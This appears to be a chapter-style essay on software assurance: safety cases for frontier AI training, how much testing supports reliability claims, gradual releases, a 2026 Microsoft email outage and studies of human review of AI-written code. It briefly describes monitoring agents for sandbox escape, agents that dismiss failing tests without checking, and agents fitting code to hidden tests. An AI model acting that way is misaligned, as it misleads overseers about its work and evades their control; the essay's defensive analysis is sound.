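A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before any laboratory continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which the most advanced models learn from rewards. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

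Suppose a safety case claims that no agent in training can reach the internet without someone noticing. If its only evidence is that there were no alarms last month, the argument fails, because a broken monitor would also have produced none. The laboratory needs three other pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Attempts to reach the internet from inside each sandbox, and from a machine with a working connection | An open route, or a faulty test |
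| Share of planted escape attempts that led a person to stop the run | A broken monitor, or staff who dismiss its alarms |
| Number of runs scanned, compared with the number started | Runs that the monitor never received |

The laboratory would have to repeat these checks whenever it changes the sandbox or the monitor. The checks also wouldn't cover an escape route that nobody had thought to try.

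thezvi doubts that OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thinks that carrying it out fully would be a great improvement on current practice. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both belong to the organisation whose model is under review.

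Anthropic has arranged for METR, an outside organization, to investigate its four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR can look for cases that Anthropic's own searches missed. Employees may share confidential information with METR. Anthropic has also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. Other researchers can use it to check Anthropic's interpretation of that run, but not its claim that 481 million transcripts contain no other incident as serious.

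## How much testing is enough, and how should a team work and release?

A finite number of tests can support only a limited claim about how rarely a program fails. Suppose a program gives a wrong result for a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from that use. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 3/n, this chance is

(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 5%.

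A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. The number of tests grows quickly as the claim gets stronger:

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests that must all pass | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

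The formula holds only if the test inputs resemble the real ones. Tests on 30,000 pump orders from adult wards show almost nothing about how the software will handle orders for newborns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, write that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody at the time knew how to convert a result from one environment to the other.

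A single failure raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 47,000 tests. If the team repairs the fault, strictly speaking it has a new program and has to start counting again, because the repair may have introduced another fault. If the team's agents change the program every hour, no version lasts long enough for the 8 hours and 20 minutes of tests. The team can argue that a small change can't affect the rest of the program, but then its confidence depends on that argument as well as on the tests.

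### One failure in a billion hours

The usual safety target for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that the official figure excluded software faults, and they considered this exclusion unreasonable. They also show that the target is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years, a system that just met the target would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

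Testing can't show that software meets this target. The test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, it would take about 34 years.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to measure how quickly a program improves as programmers repair it, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight to one in a billion. But at ten inputs a second, testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault alone.

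Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowdown in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

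Another shortcut is to run the tests faster than real time, which works for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli put the expected testing time at 16 days. With one input a day, it is 1.3 years. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so its tests can't run much faster than real time, and the expected time is 1.14 million years.

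The third shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two of the three versions fail together only about once in 93 million hours. If they aren't, the system could fail as often as once in about 100 hours. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The versions written by coding agents, described earlier, did too.

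A team also can't show by testing that two versions fail independently. If they fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test has a more than 90% chance of never showing a joint failure. Measuring such a rate directly would take as long as testing the whole system.

### Combining tests, proof and design

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that different kinds of evidence together support a stronger claim than testing alone, but not one strong enough for the most demanding systems. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they distinguish two kinds of claim. Tests can show that the failure rate is below some limit. Proofs and careful development are evidence that the program may have no faults.

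A hypothetical example shows how proof and testing combine. Suppose a particular fault, if it exists, would affect one input in 10,000. A team without a proof puts the chance that the fault exists at 50%. A team with a proof puts it at 10% rather than zero, because the specification could be wrong. After 30,000 tests without a failure, these chances fall to about 5% and 0.6%. If the fault would affect only one input in a billion, the same tests leave both estimates practically unchanged, so only the proof helps.

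The 10% in this example is a guess, and real teams have little data to base it on. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects figures on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false. They also say that faster computers let teams simulate far more use than they could in the 1990s, so the main doubt is often whether the test program and its oracle are right. Simulating a billion pump orders won't catch a missing 60 if the expected answers leave it out too.

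Good design can reduce how reliable the software has to be. Suppose the drug pump has a mechanical valve that closes when the flow gets dangerously high. If the software causes such a flow less than once in 10,000 hours and the valve sticks less than once in 1,000 attempts, a patient gets a dangerous flow less than once in 10 million hours. The team can test both parts with 30,000 hours of pump operation, which 100 pumps can complete in under two weeks, and 3,000 trials of the valve. The calculation again assumes that the failures are independent, but a valve and a program have much less in common than two programs written from the same specification. The valve does not protect against a flow that is too low.

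Engineers disagree about whether numbers like these belong in a safety argument. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect reject failure rates for software altogether, because demanding them tempts people to deceive themselves. Others have defended the aviation standard of the time, which required good practice instead of a demonstrated failure rate, on the grounds that testing for a billion hours is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reply that comparing two sets of practices still means asking which makes accidents less likely.

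Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that teams can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that a team that only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce the risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level, but also notes that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Bishop similarly writes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that testing gives an upper limit on the unsafe failure rate, but that this limit is too high for critical systems such as avionics.

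Even expensive analyses often fail. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that claims that accidents are extremely improbable have often turned out wrong, and that dishonesty isn't needed to explain this. A team should therefore expect some faults to survive all its checks, and release its code in a way that limits the harm those faults can do.

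### Releasing a little at a time

In shadow running, the new version receives copies of real requests while the old one continues to answer them. The team compares the two sets of answers, much as the hospital compared its software with the pharmacists' calculations. The inputs are representative because they are real, and a service with 30,000 requests a day gets 30,000 trials a day. The team has to make sure the shadow version can't take real actions, such as charging a customer's card a second time. Shadow running can't show how people will respond to the new version's answers, because users don't see them.

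In a canary release, the new version serves a small share of users or machines first, and the team watches for faults. The name comes from the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a canary that serves 10,000 requests will meet it at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A 95% chance of triggering the failure takes about 30,000 requests. A person or an automated check also has to detect the failure, which is harder if the old version fails occasionally too. Suppose the old version fails on one request in 1,000, so the team expects about 10 failures in 10,000 requests. If the team stops the release at 17 or more failures, it will stop a version that is no worse than the old one about 3% of the time, and will catch a version that fails twice as often only 78% of the time.

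The canary group should be a random sample. A company's own staff are convenient, but they may all have new laptops and know how to avoid the program's weak points. A canary release is also an experiment on real users. That is acceptable for a shop's search page, but an error such as a missing factor of 60 in a new pump program should be found before any patient uses it.

When monitoring shows a problem, rolling back to the previous version is usually the fastest remedy. Some teams also use feature flags, settings that turn off one part of a program without reinstalling it. Both can fail if the new version has already changed the data. For example, if the new version stored patients' weights in grams, the old version would read 80,000 grams as 80,000 kilograms. The team should rehearse the rollback with data the new version has written.

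### A fault that survived a gradual release

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the failure affected hundreds of British hospitals, GP practices and community services. Some of them cancelled operations, and some staff had to use paper records.

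Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden Windows defect on gateway servers, the machines that connect users to the service. The defect came from a fix that Microsoft began installing in July, and it existed only in a special configuration for these servers. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), said the fix went through the company's "safe deployment" process over several weeks. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

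The defect made tasks queue for a shared resource, and the queues grew worse on newer machines with more processor cores. Microsoft's load tests had mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores. Even on the newer machines, the queues became a serious problem only under heavy load, which in November had three causes:

- Nearly 14% of the gateway capacity was out of service, so the other servers each had about 16% more work. Lamanna attributed this to an unrelated issue the day before, while Microsoft called it planned maintenance in the final report.
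- About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, the company's chat and meeting program, had moved to the same servers.
- North American traffic reached its daily peak.

When some servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others and overloaded them too. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* reports that more than 80% became unresponsive in less than two hours. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but what Lamanna called a separate issue stopped them from working.

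The servers had handled an enormous number of requests in three months of worldwide use, but these were not independent trials of the conditions that mattered, because all the servers shared the same daily peaks. If we treat the period as about 100 daily trials, it supports only the claim that such a failure happens on fewer than 3% of days, or less than about once a month. Even that assumes the 100 days included the full range of conditions, and the combination of conditions in November may not have occurred on any of them. A load test on the newest machines, with a seventh of them switched off and the Teams traffic added, would have been a much better check than another three months of ordinary days.

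The age of the defect also slowed the recovery. Lamanna said normal rollback and feature flags couldn't quickly undo a change from months earlier, so engineers had to build an update that restored the old code. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), they had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. Waiting traffic immediately overloaded many of the restored servers.

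An outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud in October 2025 was over in about eight hours. ITPro's *The Microsoft Azure outage explained* describes how a faulty configuration change got through because a software bug had disabled the protective checks. Microsoft blocked all further changes and went back to the "last known good" version. The two systems differ in many ways, but a recent change is usually easier to identify and undo.

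Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans to divide the gateway capacity into smaller, separate zones and change how Teams traffic moves after a failure. These changes would limit the damage from the next hidden defect, whatever it is, so they are more useful than a test for this one defect.

#### Was AI involved?

Microsoft stated that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026). El Cronista reports that Microsoft's final document also rules out the use of AI tools. Only Microsoft has the records to check these statements. The outage is still relevant to generated code, because a fix written by an assistant could contain the same defect and pass the same tests and gradual release.

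In early 2026, the Financial Times reported on an internal Amazon briefing note that linked a series of outages partly to AI-assisted changes. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that none had involved AI-written code.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant how to clear a backlog, gets bad advice and types the command by hand. The resulting outage involves AI but no AI-written code. Rehearsing the command on a copy might prevent it, but stricter testing of generated code would not. Outsiders would need the incident records to judge which description of Amazon's outages is more accurate. A team can avoid this confusion about its own work by recording whether AI wrote, suggested or ran each change.

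### A routine for a team

Suppose an online shop wants to let customers download old invoices. Before an agent writes anything, a person who knows the business should write the acceptance checks, which state what the finished feature must do. One check is that customers can download their own invoices. Another is that a customer who enters somebody else's invoice number is refused. People tend to forget the second check if they write the tests after seeing the download button work.

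In experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, models found fewer faults when they wrote tests in the same conversation as the code. This supports writing the tests first and having separate authors for the code and the tests. The easiest way to separate them is to start a new conversation, but for code that handles money or personal data, a person should write the most important tests, or at least the expected answers.

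The team should then divide the work into small changes, for example by adding the ownership check first, then the download and then the button. The evidence for this is less direct. Agents in *LoLBench* often failed at large changes because they missed places that needed changing, and a small change has fewer such places. A small change is also easier to undo without losing other work, and if something breaks after a release, the team has fewer lines to check.

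An automatic system should run the tests and save the raw output where the agent can't edit it. The agents in *FeatureArc* usually dismissed failing tests as unrelated to their work without checking. With saved output from before and after the change, a colleague could check in a minute whether the failures were related to it.

Finally, one named person should be responsible for each change. That person should be able to explain what it does, decide whether it is ready, and roll it back. This step has the weakest evidence, since none of the studies described here compared teams with and without a named person. Human reviewers at Anthropic dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments, so a person in charge may still miss problems. But without one, the agent's user and the reviewer may each assume that the other understood the change.

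### Does someone have to read every line?

Reading the code takes the most effort of any part of such a routine, and programmers disagree about whether all code is still worth reading. Some want a person to read every line before release. Others, such as the software company StrongDM in 2026, rely instead on tests that check what the finished program does and are hidden from the agents that write the code.

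#### What happened to review at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens to human review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

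The company reached its goal after ten months. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025. The researchers attribute only part of this increase to AI, and their main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

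The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. Review changed in several ways:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total, but many more also went unreviewed. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without a comment.

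This had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't suddenly drop, not that much of the old human review had been unnecessary. Their measures miss outages, code that is getting harder to maintain, and faults that nobody has found yet. The invoice flaw from the shop example would not appear in their data until somebody noticed it. The company also labelled the AI-written changes itself, and may have used AI for safer changes.

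This is only one company, with unlimited budgets for AI tools, but review has also become less common elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes that did, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, fewer than 30% of changes got a human review. This is partly an old habit, since only about 50% of these developers' changes were reviewed in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

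Many reviewers now use AI themselves. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand a pull request or guide their review, and 13% to 23% let it post comments on its own. Most (89%) also checked whether AI comments on the pull requests they reviewed were valid. This checking takes time, so automated review doesn't remove all of the reviewer's work.

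#### The case for reading and the case for hidden tests

The main argument against reading all the code is that nobody has the time. At 300 lines an hour, a careful reader would need about 1,800 hours, or most of a working year, to read the 535,000 lines Bun had before its port. Agents translated that code in 11 days. Readers under that pressure start to skim, and people also miss faults in code they do read, as Moonwell's reviewers did.

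The main argument for reading the code is that tests check only a sample of its behavior. Suppose a program passes 2,000 hidden tests that resemble real use. By the rule at the start of this section, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 667, or about 1,500 failures a day for a service with a million daily requests. Hidden tests are also unlikely to include the secret value that activates malicious code, but someone reading the code may notice that it compares its input with a strange number. When a system fails, someone who has read the code will probably find the cause sooner.

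Hidden tests also become less useful over time. If an agent learns after each attempt which tests failed, it can gradually fit its code to them without seeing them. A team can keep a second set of hidden tests for the final decision and replace it after a few uses.

Neither method is enough for dangerous code, and code that can do little harm hardly needs both. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes can go through without a human, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. The safety standards for aircraft and cars follow the same principle when they demand more evidence at higher levels. A team could use rules like these:

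| Worst likely result | Example | Who reads the code | How the team releases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuisance that is easy to undo | Layout of a web page | AI reviewer, with people reading a random sample | To everyone, with a tested rollback |
| Lost or exposed money or data | Invoice downloads | A person reads everything that controls access or payments | Shadow running, then a canary |
| A hidden danger in an AI system | Monitor for agents | A person reads every line and plants known bad cases | Alongside the old monitor, which stays on |
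| Injury or death | Drug pump | A person who didn't write it reads every line | Hardware tests, then a supervised trial |

The random sample in the first row helps the team estimate how many serious faults it is missing. If people carefully read 100 of 1,000 changes and find no serious fault, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 30 of the 1,000 contain one. This assumes the readers notice every serious fault in the changes they read. If they notice only half, the limit is about 60.
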